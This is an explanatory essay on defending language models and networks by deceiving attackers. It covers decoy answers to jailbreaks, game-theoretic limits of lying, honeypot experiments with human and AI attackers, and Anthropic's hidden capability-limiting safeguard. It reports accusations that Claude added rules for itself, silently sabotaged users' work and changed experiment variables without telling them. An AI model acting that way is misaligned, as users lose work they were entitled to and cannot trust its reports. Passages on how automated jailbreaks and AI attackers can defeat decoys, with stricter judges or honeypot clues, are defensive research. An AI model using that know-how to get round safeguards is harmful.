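ProAct and HoneyTrap both need a way to decide when to deceive a user. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes using the decoy itself to help decide. A separate "bait model" adds a vague, unusable answer and a follow-up question, and the user's next message may reveal what they want. This could serve as a second test, as the maze does for crawlers, but the paper reports no large-scale measurements. It also proposes scoring decoys on how well they attract attackers and whether they contain dangerous information that someone could use.

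*Training with Honeypots* (2026) goes further by building the decoy into the model that answers requests. Its training encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, but if a jailbreak succeeds, the model tends to produce an answer that an automated judge considers harmful but that has little practical use. This can work even if no detector has noticed the attack. However, a person who tries to follow the answer's instructions can find out that they don't work.

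## Whether an attacker who expects lies can still be deceived

The attackers in the ProAct and HoneyTrap tests did not know that the defender might answer with decoys. Real attackers can find out from published papers, from one another, or from campaigns that fail even though every test succeeded. An attacker who knows how the defender chooses replies can ignore the replies, so false ones can't leave that attacker worse off than no replies at all.

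### A game with adjustable lies

Suppose an attacker has many candidate attacks, such as different wordings of a spam message, and each has a 20% chance of getting past the filter. The attacker tests a candidate, sees the report "passed" or "blocked", and decides whether to launch a campaign with it. A campaign gains 1 if it gets through and loses 1 if it doesn't. The defender reports every passing candidate as "passed", but also gives that report to a blocked candidate with probability q. After a "passed" report, the chance that the candidate really passes is

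0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

An attacker who knows q launches only if this chance exceeds one half, which requires q below 0.25. The table gives the average payoff per candidate tested.

| q | Candidates reported as "passed" | Chance that "passed" is true | Payoff if the attacker knows q | Payoff if the attacker believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truth) | 20% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
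| 0.25 | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 0 | −0.6 |

With no reports at all, launching every candidate would yield 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the attacker launches nothing and gets 0. The informed attacker averages at least 0 for any choice of q, and only the attacker who believes every report can average less.

The same holds for any set of reports and any pattern of lies. If u is the attacker's payoff, a an action and m a report, then

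Σ P(m) × max over a of E[u | a, m] ≥ max over a of E[u | a].

The left side is the payoff of an attacker who picks the best action after each report, and the right side is the payoff of one who picks a single action and ignores the reports. The first attacker can always copy the second, so the left side can't be smaller. A filter that always gives false answers does worse than one that gives none, because the attacker can reverse them.

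False feedback harms an attacker more than no feedback only if the attacker believes something false. Such beliefs last longer when the lies are hard to check or the attacker has little time to learn the defender's policy.

### Why silence may suit the defender better

At q = 0.25, the attacker breaks even on average by launching. Suppose the attacker launches anyway. Out of 100 candidates, 40 get a "passed" report, of which 20 succeed and 20 fail. So 20 campaigns still reach their victims, the same number as under truthful reports, compared with none under silence.

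A believable lie is therefore better than silence only if the defender gains more from each failed campaign than it loses from each successful one. That could happen if failed campaigns expose a large network of the attacker's accounts. A defender who mainly wants to protect victims should either stay silent or raise q above 0.25, which has the same effect as silence because the attacker stops acting on the reports.

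The result is different when most attacks get through. If 70% of candidates pass, an attacker with no reports launches every candidate and earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on each. Suppose the defender reports "blocked" for every candidate that fails and for three-sevenths of those that pass. Of 100 candidates, 60 get a "blocked" report, and half of those reports are false. Launching these 60 would earn nothing on average, so the attacker can drop them and launch the other 40, which all succeed.

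The attacker still earns 0.4 per candidate, the same as under silence, but the number of successful campaigns falls from 70 to 40. The limit on how much lies can hurt the attacker doesn't limit how much they can help the defender. The example is somewhat artificial, because a defender who suspects an account enough to lie to it could often block its campaigns too.

### Who has to keep a promise

Economists call the game above Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The sender chooses a reporting rule in advance, the receiver knows the rule, and the sender can't depart from it after seeing the facts. Software can provide this commitment. A filter applies the same rule millions of times, and attackers can estimate q by comparing its reports with the results of their campaigns. But the defender can change the rule without telling anyone.

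In a signalling game, the sender, here the defender, learns the facts before choosing what to say. If the sender can report anything without penalty and the two sides want opposite things, the reports carry no information. If the attacker trusted "passed", the defender would have a reason to say it about every blocked candidate and never about a passing one, so the attacker ignores the reports. A signal can still be informative if faking it would hurt the sender. A message that arrives in a victim's inbox is good evidence that the filter lets such messages through, because the defender could fake this only by delivering the spam.

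Security games began as models of guards and patrols. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker learns how often each target has a guard but not where the guards are on a given day. Versions with deception also let the defender disguise the targets. Their results depend heavily on whether the attacker believes the disguises or knows how common they are. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that deception games typically assume that each player knows how far the others can manipulate the data. If the players have to estimate this, more sophisticated strategies emerge.

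| Model | Can the defender commit to a rule? | What the attacker knows | Attacker's payoff in the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes | The rule, including q | 0 to 0.2 |
| Signalling with free reports | No | What the defender wants | 0 |
| Security game with a trusting attacker | Yes, in secret | Only the reports | −0.6 to 0.2 |

### Whether to publish the classifier

A related group of models concerns whether a defender should reveal the classifier to people who will change their behaviour to suit it. In an early model by Dalvi and colleagues (2004), a spam filter predicts how spammers will alter their messages and adjusts its decisions in advance. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that this depends on spammers responding to the original filter rather than the adjusted one. Publishing the adjustment would therefore remove the defender's advantage. If spammers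 change nothing, the adjusted filter also misclassifies some messages that the original got right.

Later models include honest people who also adapt, and in these models secrecy can lead a service to reject them. Suppose honest applicants for an account score at least 6, abusive ones score at most 5, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2. If the service publishes a threshold of 8, every honest applicant can reach it and no abusive one can. If it hides the threshold, an honest applicant who scores 6 and guesses that 6 is enough will not try to raise their score, and the service will reject them.

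*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding the classifier the "price of opacity" and gives conditions under which it is positive. In the example, publishing the classifier works because abusive applicants can't fake more than two points. A spammer who can add as many good words as needed has no such limit, so publishing a spam filter's word weights would mostly help spammers.

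### When the attacker can check

An attacker who doubts a "passed" report may be able to test it before launching a campaign. If each check costs c and always gives the right answer, an attacker who checks every candidate with a "passed" report earns

0.2 − (0.2 + 0.8q) × c

per candidate. This is better than giving up whenever c is smaller than the chance that "passed" is true. If the defender reports every candidate as "passed" and a check costs 0.01, the attacker earns 0.19, almost as much as with truthful reports. If a check costs 0.2 or more, checking isn't worthwhile and the lies have the same effect as silence.

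A false delivery notice achieves little, because spammers can easily check delivery with a test mailbox. But a defender who recognises the test mailbox can deliver the message there and block it everywhere else. The spammer then sees a real delivery that doesn't predict what will happen to the rest of the campaign. To check reliably, the spammer needs mailboxes that the defender can't connect to the test.

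How hard it is to check a language model's answer depends on the request. Running a program may show within seconds that it doesn't work. Someone who asks for a difficult laboratory procedure might need equipment, materials and weeks of work to discover that the answer was false. Decoys are therefore likely to work better when the answer is hard to check.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, apply the same reasoning to automated jailbreaks. The attacker can verify only K of the responses that its judge model accepts. If b is the chance that an accepted response is really harmful, then the chance of finding at least one real success is at most

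1 − (1 − b)^K,

however many attempts the attacker makes. With open refusals, the chance approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. If the judge recognises every real success but also accepts every decoy, b is the same as the chance that "passed" is true in the game at q = 1. With b = 0.2, one check succeeds at most 20% of the time, five checks 67% and ten checks 89%.

The model excludes attacks whose results the attacker can verify directly and with little effort, such as stealing a working key. Soosahabi and Namsani also acknowledge that an attacker can use a stricter judge. They combined six judge models and estimated the effect of different voting rules. The last two columns assume that 5% of harmful answers get past the defender's filter.

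| Judge's rule | Decoys accepted | Harmful answers missed | Limit on success, 1 check | Limit on success, 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 6 scores above 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| At least 4 of 6 scores above 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

They describe this as a trade-off, because the stricter judge rejects more of the attacker's real successes. But the loss seems small. If every attempt would produce a harmful answer without the filter, the average number of attempts before the judge accepts a real success rises only from about 21 to 24. The increase might be larger in practice, because the harmful answers in the test were direct and easy to recognise.

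### How long a mistaken belief lasts

An attacker who believes every report should eventually notice that campaigns keep failing. But failures can have other causes, such as a filter that has changed since the test. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that the reports are true and expects 30% of campaigns to fail for unrelated reasons. If the defender reports every candidate as "passed", 86% of campaigns fail. After three failures in a row, the attacker should conclude by Bayes' rule that there is a 72% chance the defender is lying.

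People may be much slower to reach that conclusion. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *The Tularosa Study* (2019). The participants were red teamers, security professionals who attack computer systems to test them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the attacks of 123 of them.

Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real machines when scanned, but every attempt to break into them failed. Some participants in both groups, with and without decoys, received the warning "There may be deception on the network."

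| Group | Participants | Average successful break-ins reported | Average EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines | Participants who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2 |

The experimenters had left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines. Decoys significantly reduced the number of successful break-ins that participants reported. The difference in stolen files was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

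Participants who faced decoys without a warning behaved much like the attacker who believes every report. They received 3,015 messages about failed EternalBlue attacks, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. Participants in earlier pilot studies had also questioned their own skills before questioning the network.

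### What a warning changed

The group with both decoys and a warning made the least progress on several measures, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that deception may work better when attackers know about it. This is consistent with the limit in the game, because the warning did not tell participants how many decoys there were or how to recognise them, so they couldn't work out how far to trust what they saw. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, but also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported that every machine "seemed like it could be a honeypot".

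Some of the evidence is ambiguous. Among participants who faced decoys, 22 unwarned people tried to log in to one, compared with 11 warned people. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this shows that the warned group progressed more slowly, but the warning may also have helped some people avoid decoys. But warned participants chose an average of 3.4 decoys as targets in their main attack tool, twice as many as unwarned ones. They also triggered their first decoy alert sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21, perhaps because they went looking for the deception.

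The paper tests many measures and omits comparisons that found no significant difference, so some results near the 5% threshold may be due to chance. The participants had only one day, while more than half said their usual engagements last a week or longer. Attackers with more time could learn more about the decoys, and those who face real consequences might be more careful.

A warning could in theory protect a network that has no decoys. If the reports in the game are all true but the attacker believes that q is 0.5, the attacker launches nothing and gives up a payoff of 0.2. A reputation for lying would then have the same effect as withholding the reports, even though the defender never lied.

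The experiment didn't confirm this. Participants with a warning but no decoys reported fewer successful break-ins than those with neither, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone. Some participants did blame deception that wasn't there, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception". The warning may have had little effect because the simulated network had few of the faults and oddities that people could mistake for traps.

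An account of the pilot studies, published by the computing research association USENIX, describes a stronger reaction. Red teamers who had been told about decoys that didn't exist spent a lot of time looking for them, and assumed that machines that looked or behaved unusually were fake. In an earlier phase that did use decoys, a warning made the participants more cautious but didn't help them identify the decoys. They avoided Windows XP machines and concentrated on Windows 7 machines, although both groups included real machines and decoys.

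Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also summarise the Moonraker study, whose method was closer to falsifying a classifier's replies. Its software intercepted certain commands on a computer and returned prepared output. Fewer participants completed their task when the computer gave false output, and those who did took longer. None of the participants knew about the deception, so the study doesn't show whether a warning would have helped them.

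### AI attackers and decoys

An AI attacker doesn't get frustrated or tired the way a person does, so the results for red teamers may not carry over. *Perry* (2025) tested an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The attacker stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the ten trials with each of three decoy strategies. About 90% of its commands went to decoys. The drop in thefts is weak evidence, because an attacker that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail all ten trials about 11% of the time.

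*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared a false answer with an unhelpful one. A simulated records service leaked a real access key at one address. One version of the defence returned an error at that address, while another returned a fake key and cut off any client that used it. The attacker was a small language model with 4 billion parameters.

| Reply at the leaking address | Sessions in which the attacker stole records | Sessions in which the service cut off the attacker |
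|---|---|---|
| Real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fake key prevented no more thefts than the error did, as one would expect if lying to an attacker works no better than telling it nothing. But thefts had already fallen to zero, so the experiment couldn't have detected a further reduction. The benefit of the fake key was that it identified the attacker. In a separate trial, a somewhat larger model ignored decoys placed beside the real leak and stole the records in six requests, since an attacker with a real way in has no need to explore false ones.

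Neither experiment's attacker was told to expect lies. Soosahabi and Namsani gave this warning to PAIR, one of the automated jailbreaks used to test ProAct, by telling its judge that the target might deliberately give cooperative but useless answers. They also repeated each apparently successful request three times and required the judge to accept at least two of the responses. Their decoys consist of a friendly opening, a harmless passage built from the request's words in shuffled order, and a follow-up question.

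| Attack on 50 harmful goals | Stopped by a decoy | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original PAIR, open refusals | 0 | 5 |
| Original PAIR, decoys | 43 | 0 |
| Warned PAIR, open refusals | 0 | 5 |
| Warned PAIR, decoys | 35 | 2 |

The warning helped only a little, and the difference of two successes could be due to chance. But the warned attack still stopped as soon as an answer passed its tests. An attacker who took the warning seriously would collect several promising answers and have a person check them, the strategy that raises the limit in Soosahabi and Namsani's model.

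Specific clues may help an attacker much more than a general warning. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii, an AI program that tests systems by attacking them, correctly identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time without special instructions and 97% of the time with clues about how to detect them. Anyone can find such clues by studying an open-source honeypot, but they would be harder to collect if the defender wrote new decoys for each system.

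In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoy pages and credentials that an AI model plans after reading a web application's code. A client that accesses a decoy, or attacks a part of the application that the plan marks as risky, gets all later replies from an isolated copy of the application. Any later attack that succeeds affects only the copy.

The attackers were not told whether there were decoys, but they were told to distrust convenient shortcuts and verify them. Even so, the defence cut the number of real applications Claude Opus 4.8 broke into from 26 of 40 to 5. For ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had already used, the number fell from 20 of 40 to none, though only 31 of the runs with this defence were valid.

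Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret as genuine in 80 runs with decoys, so it seems to have lost access to most of the real applications without believing the false secrets. The defence needs an attacker to reveal itself by touching something, which a suspicious attacker can still do. Roh and colleagues did not compare the isolated copy with blocking the same clients, so the false replies may have added no protection. They also did not test an attacker that changes identity or has a method for detecting deception.

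ARTEX was easier to fool, reporting a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. It sometimes caught a lie by checking it. In one run, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy after trying it and failing to log in, but then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine.

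## What hidden and false answers cost honest users

An attacker who expects false answers can check them, ask again or ignore them. Honest users have little reason to do any of this, so they are more likely to rely on a false answer. Anthropic ran into this problem with a safeguard on its model Claude Fable 5. It announced the safeguard on 9 June 2026 and agreed to replace it the next day.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

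Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to copy the model. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

Anthropic treated a fourth kind of request differently. Anthropic's original *System Card* (2026), which covers Fable 5's abilities and risks, described a safeguard against using the model for frontier language-model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Willison quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

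Anthropic said it could weaken an answer by changing the prompt, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers (a steering vector) to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction, or by attaching a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, also quotes an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully" to requests, which would have made the weakening harder to notice.

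Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations sent no more requests than the average customer, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The share would be lower if AI developers use Claude more than most customers do, which seems likely.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that protests began within hours. On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction on frontier development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that developers who connect their own programs to Claude would receive a reason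 for each refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's card records the revision on 11 June.

### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips, for national-security reasons.

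In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained why it kept the safeguard hidden. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower, produce very few false positives and be ready sooner.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10 for how closely they resemble frontier development. The requests that the company wants to restrict score at least 8 in plain wording, but a developer who sees a notice can reword them to lower the score by up to 3. A hidden safeguard can use a threshold of 8 because developers don't know to reword their requests, while a visible one needs a threshold of 5 to catch the reworded versions. If 100 in every million honest requests score at least 8 and 2,000 score at least 5, the company has to choose between secretly weakening 100 honest answers and openly switching 2,000.

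In this example, the visible safeguard is better for honest users if a secretly weakened answer harms them more than 20 times as much as a switch they are told about. That is plausible for research, where someone might build on a bad answer for weeks but could move to another model within minutes of seeing a notice. It is less plausible for a casual question.

Goldman reports that after the reversal, Anthropic told users to expect more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This fits the company's argument, but a safeguard built in a hurry would probably produce more false positives anyway. The 0.03% estimate can't confirm the argument either, because it includes all affected requests and doesn't show how many came from people the safeguard wasn't meant for.

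The argument also assumes that developers don't look for the hidden safeguard, but Anthropic had announced it. A rival laboratory could have written programming tasks with known answers, sent half in plain wording and disguised the other half as ordinary work. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 60% to 40%, about 95 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The laboratories the safeguard was meant to stop were therefore the best able to detect it, while a graduate student with one project would be unlikely to run such a test.

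### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, complained that Anthropic had restricted his access "in an under the table fashion" and called the company anti-science. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals.

Others objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening everyone else's. He proposed that the company with the best model should give everyone else access but not use it for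 frontier research itself. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Anthropic replied that its restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

Making the safeguard visible addressed only the complaint about secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that a company may legitimately keep its model from competitors, even for partly commercial reasons, but that hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake.

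Whether Anthropic should restrict frontier development depends on how dangerous it would be for other companies to catch up, and on how fairly Anthropic, as a competitor, can judge that danger. Even someone who agrees with Anthropic on both points has reason to object to hiding the restriction, because some of the people affected would be doing permitted work.

### Errors that users cannot trace

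Someone who gets a weakened answer by mistake may not know there is anything to complain about, unlike someone who gets a refusal. This also hurts the company, because complaints from honest users are one of the ways it finds out about false positives.

Developers also lose the ability to debug. If a program written with Claude's help runs slowly, the cause could be the developer's design, an ordinary mistake by the model or a hidden safeguard. Suppose that 2% of normal answers fail, that every weakened answer fails, and that the safeguard weakens a share w of a user's answers. The share of failures caused by the safeguard is then

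w / (w + 0.02(1 − w)).

This is about 1.5% for an average user, with w at 0.03%, and about 96% for a user at one of the affected organisations, with w at 30%. An average user who blames the safeguard for a failure is therefore almost always wrong, as is an affected user who blames their own code. Neither can tell which kind they are without running a test like the rival laboratory's.

A notice solves this even if it gives no reason. Under the revised policy, a program that sends a flagged request to Claude gets a refusal with a category, such as cybersecurity or frontier development. Anthropic says the developer can then write code to retry the request or pass it to another model.

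In research, a hidden error can also lead to a false conclusion. A scientist might compare a new training method with a standard one and ask Claude to write the code for both. If the classifier flags only the new method, that method gets worse code. The scientist may conclude that the new method doesn't work, and readers of the paper may not try it. Repeating the experiment with the same model would probably give the same result, because the classifier would flag the new method again.

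### Benchmarks and safety tests

Anyone who measures a model through the public service also measures its safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, without some of the safeguards. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, show how much safeguards can affect a measurement.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
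| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its trials. If the safeguards made no difference to the other trials, those with a switch must have averaged about 18 points lower than they would have with Mythos 5 (the 3.7-point gap divided by 0.209). Because the switches were visible, Anthropic could count them and explain the gap. With a hidden safeguard, an outside tester would see only the 84.3% score and conclude that Fable 5 was slightly worse at every programming task. A customer whose work never triggers the classifiers would get the better model but couldn't tell that from the test.

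The same problem affects tests of whether a model is dangerous. Researchers want to know how much a model could speed up AI development, and the hidden safeguard was designed to lower its performance on that work. They would then learn little from a low score about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguard or stole the weights. The low score would also look like sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and testers would have to work out whether the model or the company had caused it.

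Some outside evaluators who work with Anthropic can avoid this, because the company gives them versions of a model without its training against harmful requests. Academics and journalists who use the public service don't have this option, and their results are the ones that don't depend on the company's cooperation.

Weakening a model while it runs can also affect its behaviour in ways that testers need to know about. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show what looked like distress. The launched version did not increase these signs. But an outside tester who saw such behaviour in a live model without knowing about the safeguard could easily have mistaken it for a fault in the model itself.

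### Suspicion after the reversal

In November 2026, five months after Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguard, users again accused Claude of secretly spoiling their work. Pearl (2026) describes two of the complaints in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Pietro Schirano, who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

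Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or that it degraded Claude's answers about AI research when serving them. He suggested that some reports showed "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. He also noted that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card.

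The evidence that Claude deliberately sabotaged users' work is weak. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) points out that the accusers had released screenshots but no full records or repeatable experiments. Some relied on Claude's admission of a mistake, which proves little because a model will usually apologise to an annoyed user even when its work was good. Breunig had a similar problem in his own experiments, where Claude changed several variables between runs without telling him. He mostly fixed it with stricter instructions, and he saw the same kind of failure in other companies' models and in models with their safeguards removed. This suggests a general weakness in models that work for long periods without asking questions.

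When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the latest version of Claude, on 9 November, it announced that it had limited some of the model's AI research skills during training, including optimising code for AI chips, to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. A user who noticed this weakness could reasonably wonder whether it came from the announced limit or another secret one.

If Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude agreed to add a rule he wanted, then removed it without telling him. The cause matters for judging Anthropic, but whatever the cause, the customer has a product that doesn't do what they think it does. Before June, most customers would probably have called this a bug. Breunig attributes the loss of trust among AI developers largely to the hidden safeguard. It is unclear from the accusations how much the safeguard contributed, because many of the same people already distrusted Anthropic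 for other reasons. Goldman mentions earlier complaints about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### When the law requires a reason

In some fields, the law requires defenders to explain their decisions. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict it for being illegal or for breaking their terms. The duty covers removing content, demoting it and suspending an account, and the law's introduction mentions shadow banning. The service must give the facts it relied on, state whether it used automated tools and explain how the user can contest the decision. If it has the user's contact details, it must do this by the day the restriction begins.

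The law makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as advertising spread through bots and fake accounts, so a platform can still hide a spammer's posts without telling the spammer. But a network of fake accounts that spreads political propaganda isn't obviously commercial, so its operator may be entitled to an explanation that helps it avoid detection next time.

The exception also depends on the classifier being right. A small shop that a platform mistakes for a spammer is still entitled to reasons, but it gets none because the platform believes the exception applies. The shop can complain only if it discovers the restriction some other way.

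Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, discovered that X had restricted his account in October 2023 after he shared an article about a proposed EU law on child abuse material. X's automated systems had wrongly connected the post with child sexual exploitation, and other users had trouble finding him in searches. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to give him proper reasons. In a separate judgment, it treated the restriction as an automated decision with significant effects on him, which gave him a right to information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The rulings come from a national court of first instance, so they don't bind courts in other countries, but they show that the duty to give reasons applies to restrictions that a platform would rather not reveal.

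In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice gave more detail on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

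That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can help an attacker copy a classifier. The risk is smaller here because each person can ask only about their own data, so an attacker would need many real identities to get many explanations. If a company argues that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the court requires it to give the information to a regulator or a judge, who then decides how much the customer may see.

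In the United States, lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without revealing how many years would have been enough.

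This lets an honest applicant know what to work on while keeping the threshold hidden. It generally doesn't apply when a bank declines a card payment in a shop, which is one reason banks can send such vague codes for those declines. The United States also has no general federal equivalent of Article 17 for hidden restrictions on social media.

None of these rules clearly covers a weakened answer from a language model. Article 17 concerns content that users ask a service to store, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions require a legal or similarly serious effect, which a bad piece of code would rarely have. Anthropic changed its policy because of its customers' reaction, and a company with less vocal customers might have kept it.

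### Telling honest users more

A defender can give honest users some of the information they need without explaining everything. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What an honest user can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without detail | Avoid relying on the affected answer | One bit per probe, immediately |
| Notice with a category | Also see which rule to question | At most 2.3 bits with four categories |
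| Delayed reasons | Redo the affected work later | The same information, but later |
| Appeal to a human | Get a wrong decision reversed | A second, slower answer on a few probes |
| Fuller access for verified users | Avoid most false positives | Nothing, without a verified account |

Adding a category to a notice helps attackers less than the figure suggests. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack already knows which rule the request breaks, so they learn almost nothing from seeing "cybersecurity" in the notice. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the cybersecurity classifier can tell from the category that the service made a mistake.

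Delaying the reasons suits services that worry mainly about rapid probing. A language-model company could send each customer a weekly list of the answers it had weakened. A scientist could repeat the affected experiments before publishing, and an attacker would have to wait a week for each round of results. But the scientist would still lose up to a week's work, and someone who had already acted on an answer might not be able to undo the harm. A social network in the EU couldn't delay reasons for ordinary users, because Article 17 doesn't allow it. American lenders can take up to 30 days to give reasons, which works because few people need to apply again within the month.

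People can appeal only decisions they know about, so they first need some form of notice. The Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after informing the user of a decision, and to resolve them under the supervision of qualified staff, not by software alone. Human review can be manageable if a detector flags few people. In the earlier example, the detector flags 1,000 honest clients and 95 attackers. Suppose half of each group appeals, each review takes ten minutes and reviewers are right 90% of the time. Reviewers would then work about 90 hours, restore 450 honest clients and let about five attackers back in.

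Attackers could also probe through appeals, especially if reviewers explain their decisions. The Act requires platforms to stop processing complaints, after a warning, from people who often submit obviously unfounded ones. This limits an attacker with one account more than an attacker with hundreds.

Verifying users in advance is a way to help honest users without also helping attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable. These programmes help established laboratories and security companies most. A student, a hobbyist or a small company in a poorer country may not be able to prove who they are or what their work is for. Attackers will also try to steal or buy verified accounts. The programmes do not address the complaint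 of unfair competition either, because a company is unlikely to verify its rivals.

Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Anthropic says it won't use this data to train models. The policy could correct some mistakes that users never notice, but honest customers give up some privacy and have to trust the company to look for errors that only it can see.

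The limit on Fable 5.2's research skills avoids most of these problems. Anthropic imposed it in training, so it applies to every request, and there is no boundary between flagged and unflagged requests for an attacker to find. Outside tests measure the same model that customers use. Breunig quotes Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't alter these skills while serving the model, and that for a few remaining topics the model visibly switches to an older one. The drawback is that Mythos 5.2 has the same limit, so even a verified laboratory with a harmless project gets the weaker skills.
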